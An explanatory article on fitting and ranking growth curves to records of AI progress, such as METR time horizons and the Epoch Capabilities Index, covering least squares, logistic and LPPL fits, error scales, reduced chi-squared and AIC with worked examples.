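# Comparing growth curves of AI progress with information criteria and fit statistics

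## What it means to compare growth curves of AI progress

A growth curve is a formula that gives the size of some quantity at each date. Demographers first used S-shaped growth curves for populations. Researchers now fit curves of several shapes to records of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), such as the number of notable AI systems, the number of papers published, and the best systems' test scores. The main appeal of a formula is that anyone can enter a date beyond the last data point and get a forecast. Comparing growth curves means fitting several formulas to the same record and ranking them by how closely each one matches it.

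The ranking matters because formulas that match the same past can diverge soon afterwards. The table shows three such formulas with the same starting point. The first doubles every year. The second is a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling, here 1,000. The third is a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, here year 20.

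| Year | Steady doubling | Logistic curve | Hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 4,096 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 16.8 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 999 | infinite |

Up to year 5, the logistic curve stays within 3 per cent of steady doubling and the hyperbolic curve within about 12 per cent. Someone with data for only those five years would have to use differences of that size to choose between a plateau, steady doubling and an explosion, and many measurements of AI have much larger errors.

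### Fitting a curve, and testing it

The adjustable numbers in a curve are its parameters. Steady doubling has two, a starting level and a doubling time. A logistic curve needs at least one more, for the ceiling. The gap between a data point and the curve at the same date is a residual. The usual way to fit a curve, least squares, is to pick the parameter values that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. That sum is the residual sum of squares, or RSS:

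RSS = Σ (yᵢ − f(tᵢ))²

Here yᵢ is the data value at date tᵢ, and f(tᵢ) is the height of the curve at that date. Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, and one large gap adds more to the sum than several small gaps of the same total size.

Estimates from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, can illustrate the procedure. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Taking the base-2 logarithm of these values counts doublings instead of minutes, so steady doubling becomes a straight line. The line below is the least-squares fit to GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5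 only.

| AI system | Release | Horizon in minutes | Log to base 2 | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 | 5.32 | 5.73 | −0.41 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 180 | 7.49 | 7.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (kept back) | February 2026 | 720 | 9.49 | 8.29 | 1.20 |

The line has a doubling time of 5.5 months and an RSS of 0.27. Its errors on GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 are in-sample errors because those points were used to fit it. Its error on Claude Opus 4.6 is a held-out error, and it is about three times as large as the largest in-sample error. The line predicts 5.2 hours for that model, while METR's estimate is 12 hours. This prediction is an extrapolation because the model's date is outside the range of dates used in the fit.

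Held-out data do not always test extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula that converts a general capability score into a time horizon, using a random sample of about 60 per cent of the AI systems, and checks it on the rest. Because both groups include old and new systems, a good result shows that the conversion works within the period studied, but not that it would have forecast the time horizons of later systems.

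Adding a third parameter for curvature lets the line in the example bend. Three parameters can match any three points exactly, so the RSS drops to zero regardless of what METR measured. Extended back to early 2019, when GPT-2 came out, the curve gives that system a time horizon of more than three hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, put it at 2 seconds. The straight line gives about 0.4 seconds. The curve is overfitted because its extra parameter fits chance variation in a few points. Ho and colleagues faced the same problem when they predicted time horizons from a single mathematics benchmark. They got an R squared of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, but discounted it because it was based on only about ten AI systems.

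When extrapolated, though, the bent curve predicts 11.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, almost exactly METR's figure. But this one held-out point can't show which curve predicts better, because its confidence interval is too wide. As Lee points out, METR's interval for that system runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it also includes the straight line's prediction of 5.2 hours.

The straight line is nested in the bent curve because it is the bent curve with zero curvature. When curves nest, the more general one can never have a higher RSS on the data used for the fit, since least squares could always have chosen the simpler one. Exponential growth is likewise a limiting case of the logistic curve, with the ceiling too far off to matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly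 different ceilings. METR also calls the logistic curve a poor fit to its series because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That seems too strong, since a logistic curve with a remote ceiling would fit about as well as an exponential one, although the data cannot show where the ceiling is.

### Counts, a composite index and the time horizon

Some of the longest records are counts. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used the cumulative number of notable AI systems, with 60 data points between 1950 and 2023, and the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, with one point for each year from 2008 to 2023. Such series measure activity, since every system adds one to the total however capable it is, and a running total cannot fall. If laboratories released half as many notable systems next year and each was far more capable than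 earlier ones, the curve would flatten while ability increased. Jin and colleagues nevertheless reason from their counts to the prospects of a technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people comprehensively. That inference needs a separate argument linking the counts to ability, which a good fit cannot provide. They also checked their curve on transistors per graphics chip and on internet users, but these are resources for building AI rather than measures of its ability.

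The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure ability itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, computes it from many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems. Any one benchmark is useful for a few years at most, being too hard for early systems and too easy for later ones. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, joined the benchmarks together with one equation:

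score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the AI system and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps every score between 0 and 100 per cent. A system scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A least-squares fit with a mild penalty on large values estimates all the C, D and α values together from 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume any trend over time.

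The ECI scale is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is set to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150, and these anchors determine all other values. A rise from 130 to 143 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 10 per cent more capable, and a percentage error in ECI points depends on the choice of zero. Ho and colleagues also note that fits on different amounts of data are hard to compare unless the scale is fixed. A curve fitted to the ECI should use points from only one edition.

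Epoch AI gives o1-mini, released in September 2024, an ECI score of 136.6 (90 per cent interval 133.0 to 138.0) and o3, released in April 2025, a score of 147.1. By late 2026 the best score had reached 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. The leaders in November were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other AI systems on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high ECI means strong results on benchmarks, and one number does not capture everything in those results. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

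METR's time horizon comes in units that people can picture, which may be why so many misread it. Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted this curve to the successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. The horizon h is the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. This S-shaped curve relates success to task length at a single moment, so its shape is not evidence about whether progress over the years is logistic.

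A horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. METR reports that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is also not the length of the longest task the system can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way at one point. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons at a success rate of 80 per cent are four to six times shorter.

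The human times also come from people new to the work. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and the AI systems' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with a definite goal and automatic scoring. This difference is Naam's main criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that horizons on real research work are shorter and have grown more slowly. If he is right, a curve may fit METR's series well and still give a misleading picture of progress on research work.

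Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours. In May, the newsletter essay *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added that system to its chart on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using, Time Horizon 1.1. METR needs tasks that a system fails in order to bracket its ability, and METR (2026) acknowledged that even this enlarged suite has relatively few of them for the newest systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A jump in the curve between the old suite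 and the new one could come from the change in tasks alone.

The recent end of the series, where rival growth curves start to separate, is thus also its least certain part. The overall slope is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the curve, but an error that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error of the second kind, because METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks.

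The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale used to measure progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the series may partly reflect AI systems passing through that flat range. Whether growth is called linear or exponential also depends on the units. Ho and colleagues convert capability into a time horizon with an exponential formula, so linear growth in capability is exponential growth in the time horizon.

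### Describing the past and predicting the future

Researchers can rank growth curves by how well they describe the past or by how well they predict the future. Jin and colleagues scored how well their curves fitted the historical counts, then used their preferred curve to forecast a decline around 2035 to 2040, so they based their forecast on how well the curves described the past.

The two answers can differ even when nobody has made an error. A flexible curve may fit past booms and slumps closely, which is what a historian wants, but carry into its forecast a bend that will not recur. A curve of the wrong shape may predict well for a while. If the logistic column of the first table is the truth, steady doubling overshoots by only 6 per cent in year 6, but by a factor of two in year 10. With only noisy data from the early years, a forecaster who correctly chose a logistic curve could still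 do worse in year 6 than one who wrongly chose steady doubling, because the logistic forecast also depends on a ceiling that is hard to estimate from those years.

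## Choosing the candidate curves and fitting them

A comparison can rank only the curves it includes, so no score can favour a plateau if every candidate grows without limit. The usual candidates for AI progress come from demography, the history of technology and finance. In the table, t is the date, k is the number of parameters and exp is the exponential function.

| Curve | Formula | k | Implied future |
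|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a·exp(rt) | 2 | Doublings at equal intervals, without end |
| Quadratic polynomial | a + bt + ct² | 3 | Ever slower percentage growth, or a peak and a fall if c is negative |
| Logistic | L / (1 + exp(−r(t − τ))) | 3 | A plateau at L |
| Logistic with offset | a₀ + L / (1 + exp(−r(t − τ))) | 4 | A plateau at a₀ + L |
| Multi-logistic, n waves | a₀ + the sum of n logistic terms | 3n + 1 | A plateau at a₀ plus all n ceilings |
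| Hyperbolic | A / (tc − t)^q | 3 | Infinity at the date tc |
| Log-periodic power law (LPPL) | A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ) | 7 | Quickening oscillations up to tc, then a change of regime |

In the exponential curve, a is the level at date zero and r is the growth rate, so the doubling time is 0.69/r. The quadratic has a level a, a slope b and a curvature c. If c is positive, the quantity keeps rising, but eventually by a smaller percentage each year. For a quadratic fitted to the logarithm of the data, like the bent line in the METR example above, a positive c instead means that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

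In the logistic curve, L is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and τ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve takes 4.4/r to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. Adding an offset a₀ lifts the whole curve, so it starts from a₀ instead of zero. Jin and colleagues use this version, with a width W in place of 1/r.

A multi-logistic curve has a ceiling, a midpoint and a growth rate for each wave, plus one offset, so two waves need seven parameters and three need ten. The curve levels off after the last wave the analyst includes, so the final plateau is an assumption, and the data affect only its timing and height. *The real cost of sequencing* describes decades of roughly exponential progress in computer chips as the sum of many S-curves. If that is right, an exponential curve and a multi-logistic curve can both fit the same data well, and they differ mainly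 in whether growth continues through another wave.

The hyperbolic curve has a scale A, an exponent q and a date tc at which it becomes infinite. Each doubling takes the same share of the time left until tc. That share is half when q is 1. In the hyperbolic column of the first table in the previous section, q is 12 and the share is 5.6 per cent, so the growth looks much like steady doubling at first. Nothing measurable becomes infinite, so the formula has to fail before tc. World population once followed a hyperbola closely, and a fit from 1960 put tc in November 2026. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the population left that curve around 2000. The same article notes that a hyperbola with tc around 2100 also fits reasonably well, so a good fit does little to determine tc.

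### The log-periodic power law

LPPL comes from work on financial crashes by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette. Filimonov and Sornette (2011) explain in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* that some traders imitate one another, and their herding can raise the risk of a crash. Traders with rational expectations keep the asset only if its price rises fast enough to pay them for that risk, so the price climbs faster as a crash becomes more likely.

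The formula applies to the logarithm of the price, and A is its value at the critical date tc. The negative number B sets the size of the smooth rise towards A. The exponent m is between 0 and 1, and a smaller m concentrates the acceleration closer to tc. C is the size of the oscillations, ω is their frequency and φ shifts them in time. The oscillations quicken near tc because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left until then. With ω = 8, the time left shrinks by a factor of 2.2 from one peak to the next, so peaks might come 10, 4.6, 2.1 and 0.9 years before tc. According to *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016), the cosine is only a first approximation to a wider class of functions with this property.

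At tc the curve becomes infinitely steep, but its height stays finite, unlike the hyperbolic curve's. Filimonov and Sornette treat tc as the end of the bubble and the most probable time for a crash, and they warn that the formula does not hold after it. The bubble may end in a crash or only in a change in the average growth rate. An LPPL fit to AI progress would give a date for a change but would not show whether growth then stops, slows or speeds up.

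In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey suggests fitting LPPL to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The oscillations would come from laboratories alternating between racing to release systems and pausing, in ever shorter cycles. Runchey likes that the curve can be falsified. The critical date can pass without a change, the oscillations can be missing, or the fitted m can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. But the test on m works only if the fitting program allows values outside that range, and analysts in finance usually restrict m to it.

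Runchey did not fit the curve, because METR's series is too short for seven parameters. A filter from finance supports that judgement. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) rejects any fit in which the data cover fewer than about one and a quarter oscillations, because noise can produce that many. METR's series covers about seven years, so a fit with ω = 8 would pass only if the critical date were within about four years of the latest point.

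### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

A logistic curve grows at the rate r(1 − y/L), where y is its current height and L is its ceiling. Near the bottom, y/L is almost zero, so the growth rate is almost constant, as in an exponential curve. The exponential curve with the same start is higher than the logistic curve by a factor of 1/(1 − y/L). It is 1 per cent higher when the logistic curve is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, 11 per cent higher at 10 per cent of the ceiling, and 100 per cent higher at the midpoint.

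With an initial doubling time of six months, the logistic curve takes 21 months to go from 1 to 10 per cent of its ceiling and another 19 months to reach the midpoint. If each measurement is uncertain by 20 per cent, the bend is hard to see during the first 21 months, and most of the time before the midpoint has passed once it becomes obvious.

The ceiling is hard to estimate for the same reason. Early on, the curve is close to L·exp(r(t − τ)), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later barely changes the early curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, mapped the fitting error for many pairs of ceiling and midpoint on simulated data. At first, a vast range of pairs fitted equally well. With more data, the range narrowed to a long, narrow band in which a higher ceiling went with a later midpoint. A single best pair stood out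 only later.

That test used data from a true logistic curve, but real growth may slow in some other way. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of growth that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. No amount of data from before that point could reveal the ceiling, even with perfect measurements. A logistic fit would still produce an estimate, because its formula ties the first signs of slowing to the height of the plateau, but the estimate would depend more on the choice of formula than on the data.

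The errors also tend to go in one direction. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, and those of the midpoint towards the present. They cite a July 2020 forecast of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times higher. Jin and colleagues used data ending in 2023 and put the midpoint of the current wave of AI at about 2024. This bias would produce such an estimate, though the estimate could also be correct.

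Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, likewise reports that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the highest ceiling. This may reduce the bias, but it adds another choice that parameter counts leave out. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to think growth starts to slow early.

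*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) gives a widely used rule of thumb, based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. Modis later gave the confidence as 95 per cent. The rule is difficult to apply because nobody can know that the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling, and a fit biased towards a low ceiling will often make it look as if they do. The rule is safest where independent evidence sets the ceiling, as population size does for the number of people a disease can infect.

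Knowing the growth rate in advance should also help. Sandberg and colleagues tested this with five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27 per cent of the ceiling. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 with the growth rate unknown and 1.04 with it known. Both averages make the method look more accurate than it is. It began by treating all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, the true ceiling.

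### How a program finds the best fit

Fitting a quadratic by least squares requires no search. Each parameter only multiplies something known (1, t or t²), so the RSS has a single lowest point, and solving three simple equations finds that point. Statisticians call such parameters linear. A growth rate, a midpoint or a critical date is nonlinear because it appears inside an exponential or a power. In general, no formula gives its best value, so a program has to start from a guess and improve it.

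The Levenberg–Marquardt method is a standard way of doing so, and Jin and colleagues used it. At each step the program computes the residuals, y − f. It also works out how far each point on the curve would move if each parameter changed slightly, and puts these sensitivities in a table J, with a row for each data point and a column for each parameter. It then solves this equation for δ, the change to make in the parameters:

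(JᵀJ + λD)δ = Jᵀ(y − f)

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, D holds the diagonal entries of JᵀJ, and λ is the damping. When λ is near zero, the program jumps to where the minimum would be if the curve were linear in its parameters. When λ is large, it takes a short step downhill. If the RSS falls, the program keeps the new values and lowers λ. If the RSS rises, it discards them and tries again with a larger λ.

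This can work quickly. Suppose the data are 2, 4 and 8 in years 1, 2 and 3, and the curve is exp(rt), with r as its only parameter. The best-fitting r is 0.693. Starting from 0.5, three undamped steps give 0.757, 0.699 and 0.693. The first step cuts the RSS from 14.1 to 3.2.

The method accepts only steps that lower the RSS, so it can stop at a local minimum, where the RSS is lower than at all nearby parameter values but not the lowest overall. Good starting values reduce this risk. For a logistic curve, an analyst can start with a ceiling somewhat above the highest data point, a midpoint at the date of the steepest rise, and a growth rate estimated from the slope of the early data on a logarithmic scale. Running the search from many starting points and keeping the fit with the lowest RSS is safer still, particularly when the data stop before the midpoint.

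A failed search can distort a ranking because it gives the curve a worse score than its best fit would. Since a two-wave curve is nested in a three-wave curve, the search has failed if the program reports a higher RSS for the three-wave curve on the same data.

LPPL is much harder to fit than the other curves. Changing ω or φ shifts the oscillations relative to the data, and the RSS dips whenever some of the peaks line up. Researchers used to solve for A, B and C directly and search for the other four parameters with methods designed for functions with many local minima, such as taboo search, which records the points it has already tried, and the genetic algorithm, which generates new guesses from the best earlier ones. Neither is guaranteed to find the best fit.

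Filimonov and Sornette removed most of the difficulty with a piece of school trigonometry. Writing θ for ω ln(tc − t), they replaced the single cosine with two terms:

C cos(θ − φ) = C₁ cos θ + C₂ sin θ, where C₁ = C cos φ and C₂ = C sin φ

C₁ and C₂ are linear parameters, and φ no longer appears separately. For any trial values of tc, m and ω, solving four linear equations gives the best A, B, C₁ and C₂. The program therefore searches over only three parameters, and an ordinary method such as Levenberg–Marquardt is good enough. The curve itself is unchanged, so a score that penalises parameters should still include all seven.

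To test the method, Filimonov and Sornette fitted six-month stretches of the Shanghai stock index from 1999 to 2011. They never found more than three local minima, and finding them all took at most 20 searches from random starting points. Two or three minima usually meant that LPPL fitted the prices poorly. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the method to Iranian shares. The method also lets the analyst fix the critical date, tc, at a series of values, find the best fit for each, and plot the RSS against tc. If the plot is nearly flat, the data barely constrain the critical date.

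An easier search doesn't make the curve more likely to be right. Filimonov and Sornette point out that fitting LPPL always gives some result, and *Financial bubbles* (2014) urges extreme care against overfitting. The usual safeguard is to keep only fits with m between 0.1 and 0.9, ω between 6 and 13, a negative B and a C between −1 and 1. Oscillations slower than this ω range would blend into the trend, and faster ones would follow the noise. But the ranges for m and ω come from past financial bubbles, and there is no obvious reason they should hold for AI.

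The same separation would help with multi-logistic curves. Once the midpoints and growth rates are fixed at trial values, the curve is linear in its ceilings and offset, so fitting a three-wave curve with ten parameters requires searching over only six.

### How many waves?

Before fitting a multi-logistic curve, the analyst has to decide how many waves it has. Jin and colleagues took the number from the usual history of AI, which has three peaks and two troughs. They used three waves for AI as a whole and two for systems from industry, which played almost no part in the first wave.

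History can be a good guide to the number of waves if it is independent of the record being fitted. Choosing by eye is worse, because an analyst who sees three bumps in the data and then fits three waves has used the data twice, first to choose the formula and then to fit it. The count of ten parameters covers only the second use. The same analyst would have fitted two or four waves if the bumps had been different, so the curve is more flexible than its parameter count shows. The analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the number of waves before looking at the data, or by fitting one, two, three and four waves and publishing every score.

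*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021), which Jin and colleagues cite as a precedent for computer chips, identified waves of growth with a rule as well as by eye. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years. Burg and Ausubel argued that part of this growth comes from larger chips, so they studied transistors per square millimetre instead. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using data from Fairchild and Intel. Their program looked for a steep rise across three data points followed by at least four years of near standstill, and they found six waves.

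They compared the curves by AICc, a score that penalizes each extra parameter and is better when lower. An exponential curve whose doubling time changes once, from 17 to 33 months, scored −26. A curve with two logistic waves, centred on 1979 and 2008, scored −40, and the six-wave curve scored −46. The two-wave result is fairly convincing because the exponential curve runs well below every data point after 1999.

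The case for six waves is weaker. Six waves need 18 parameters, for at most 55 yearly data points. Burg and Ausubel argue that reading the midpoints and durations directly off the data minimises overfitting, but these values are still estimated from the data and use up the same degrees of freedom. They also chose the thresholds in their rule. They match the waves to new technologies, such as silicon gates for the third and deep-ultraviolet lithography for the sixth, but only after finding the waves, and they qualify several of the matches with "perhaps". The paper also gives the last ceiling as 9.95, with a confidence interval of 6.9 to 7.0, which appears to be a misprint. These are base-10 logarithms, so the difference is a factor of about a thousand in density.

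To project future growth, Burg and Ausubel fitted another S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. It levels off after one or two more waves. They call this a speculative leap, which is fair because the curve has only six points to fit. Their record is still far better suited to counting waves than most measures of AI, because it covers half a century of a physical quantity that engineers can measure accurately.

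### Absolute or logarithmic errors

The analyst also has to choose how to measure errors. Absolute errors are in the units of the data, such as minutes. Logarithmic errors are differences between logarithms, so they measure proportional error. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for a system whose time horizon is 4 minutes, and 792 minutes for a later system whose horizon is 720. The absolute errors are 4 and 72 minutes, so the later one counts 324 times as much after squaring. In base-2 logarithms the errors are 1 and 0.138, so the earlier one counts about 53 times as much after squaring.

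This choice can change a forecast as much as the choice of curve. The next table shows the same exponential curve fitted in both ways to the four rounded METR estimates from the previous section, this time including Claude Opus 4.6. All values are in minutes.

| AI system or date | METR's estimate | Fit with logarithmic errors | Fit with absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
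| o1 | 40 | 65 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 180 | 205 | 184 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 720 | 483 | 719 |
| Forecast for February 2027 | | 2,700 | 11,000 |

The doubling time is 4.8 months with logarithmic errors and 3.0 months with absolute errors. A year after the last data point, the two forecasts differ by a factor of four. The fit with absolute errors passes almost exactly through the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which has the largest uncertainty of the four when measured in minutes, and it puts GPT-4's horizon at 15 seconds.

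Absolute errors suit data with about the same scatter at every date. Logarithmic errors suit data whose scatter grows in proportion to the level, which is closer to the pattern in METR's estimates and in chip densities. Burg and Ausubel fitted the logarithms of chip densities with a two-wave curve whose second ceiling is about 3,000 times as high as the first. In absolute units, a 1 per cent error at the second ceiling would be about thirty times the height of the entire first wave, so including that wave would barely improve a least-squares fit. Jin and colleagues used absolute errors for their counts, so the years with the largest totals have the most influence on their fits.

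The analyst has to fit and score every curve on the same scale. If the score is in minutes, an exponential curve fitted to logarithms will usually look worse than a rival fitted in minutes. A claim that METR's time horizon follows a hyperbolic curve relied on this kind of comparison.

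## Computing reduced chi-squared, AIC, MAPE and R squared

Jin and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the cumulative number of notable AI systems and reported a reduced chi-squared of 462.21, an AIC of 371.08, a MAPE of 0.4975 and an R squared of 0.9847. All four scores come from the same 60 residuals, but they seem to disagree because they measure different aspects of the fit. The R squared looks nearly perfect, yet the MAPE means that the curve misses the true count by about half its value on average.

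### Reduced chi-squared

In its full form, reduced chi-squared compares the residuals with the measurement errors:

reduced chi-squared = χ² / (N − k), where χ² = Σ ((yᵢ − f(tᵢ)) / σᵢ)²

N is the number of data points, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the measurement error at point i. Dividing each residual by σᵢ cancels the units. If the curve is right, a typical residual is about as large as the measurement error, so the score is near 1. The divisor N − k, the degrees of freedom, accounts for how fitting k parameters brings the curve closer to the data. A score far above 1 means that the curve misses a pattern in the data or the stated errors are too small, while a score far below 1 means that the curve fits noise or the stated errors are too large.

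Jin and colleagues leave out σᵢ, so their score is RSS/(N − k), a residual variance in squared units of the data. Its square root shows that the curve typically misses by 21.5 systems. Without σᵢ, a score of 1 has no special meaning. If the recorded count for any year could be wrong by about 5 systems, the score with σᵢ included would be 462.21/25 = 18.5, a bad fit. If it could be wrong by about 30, the score would be 462.21/900 = 0.51, a closer fit than the noise should allow.

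Software makes the two forms easy to confuse. LMFIT, the program Jin and colleagues used, prints the label "reduced chi-square" whether or not the user supplies measurement errors. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Modeling Data and Curve Fitting*, an example without measurement errors fits a bell-shaped curve to 101 points and gets 0.035. This means that a typical residual is 0.19 in the units of the data, so a value far below 1 is not a sign of overfitting here. The QtiPlot manual, *Data Fitting*, warns that rescaling the data changes the value. For example, converting METR's time horizons from minutes to hours divides it by 3,600.

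Even when the measurement errors are known, the reduced chi-squared of the true curve with its true parameters varies from one set of measurements to the next. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, give its standard deviation as about √(2/N) for N data points. With 1,000 points that is 0.045, so scores between 0.865 and 1.135 are within three standard deviations of 1, and we cannot use them to choose between curves. With 60 points the range widens to 0.45–1.55.

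Their other objection is that N − k reliably counts the degrees of freedom only for curves that are linear in their parameters. The curve A cos(Bx + C) has three parameters, but with a high enough frequency B it can pass through any set of points at different dates. It therefore has no degrees of freedom left, however large N is. LPPL also contains a cosine with an adjustable frequency, which is one reason to restrict ω. Some parameters can also stop affecting the fit, such as the midpoint and growth rate of a wave in a multi-logistic curve when that wave's ceiling shrinks to almost nothing.

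Andrae and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reduced chi-squared for nonlinear curves. Their objection is serious for LPPL, but the rule seems too strict for a logistic curve with plenty of data on both sides of its midpoint, because small parameter changes move such a curve almost linearly.

Andrae and colleagues recommend looking at the residuals first. In one of their examples, a team had claimed six planets around the star GJ 581, where others had found four, mainly because each added planet lowered the reduced chi-squared, from 3.46 with four planets to 2.51 with six. But when Andrae and colleagues divided the residuals by the measurement errors, the results looked much less like normally distributed noise with six planets than with four. Neither fit was good, probably because the team had assumed circular orbits and the real ones may be elliptical. Adding waves to a growth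 curve could similarly compensate for a wrong curve shape.

Some analysts who lack measurement errors choose error values that make reduced chi-squared equal 1. *Error estimation in astronomy* (Andrae, 2010) gives this as an example of bad practice. Choosing the errors this way assumes that the curve is right, so reduced chi-squared can no longer test the curve.

### AIC

AIC starts from the likelihood L, the probability density that a curve assigns to the observed data. Suppose each data point is the curve's value plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ². Hyndman (2023), in *AIC calculations*, gives the logarithm of the likelihood for this case:

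ln L = −(N/2) ln(2π) − (N/2) ln σ² − RSS/(2σ²)

For any σ², the likelihood is highest when the RSS is lowest, so least squares finds the best curve. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = RSS/N. Putting that back turns the last term into −N/2, and multiplying by −2 gives

−2 ln L = N ln(RSS/N) + N(1 + ln 2π)

The second term is the same for every curve fitted to the same N points, so it cannot affect a ranking. Dropping it and adding 2 for each parameter gives the formula that Jin and colleagues used:

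AIC = N ln(RSS/N) + 2k

For their logistic curve, the RSS is 462.21 × 57 = 26,346, so the AIC is 60 ln(26,346/60) + 6 = 371.08, which matches the printed value. The match requires k = 3, so this curve apparently had no offset. A program that keeps the constant term would print an AIC about 170 higher for the same fit. Hyndman wrote his note because people often ask him why two functions in the statistical language R return different AICs for the same regression.

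The penalty of 2 per parameter estimates how much better a curve fits the data used to fit it than new data from the same process. Hirotugu Akaike derived it in the early 1970s. Burnham and Anderson (2004) explain in *Multimodel Inference* that he found the maximised log-likelihood to be too high by about 1 for each parameter, then multiplied everything by −2 "for historical reasons". Pollock, in *The AIC Criterion*, derives the penalty by scoring the fitted curve on a second, independent sample.

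The simplest case shows where the 2 in AIC's 2k term comes from. Suppose the true curve is a constant, and the fitted curve is the average of N readings with noise variance σ². The average is fitted to those readings, so their expected RSS is (N − 1)σ². For N new readings, the expected sum of squared gaps from the old average is (N + 1)σ², because it includes the error in that average. The difference is 2σ², and dividing by σ² to match the scale of −2 ln L gives 2 for the one parameter.

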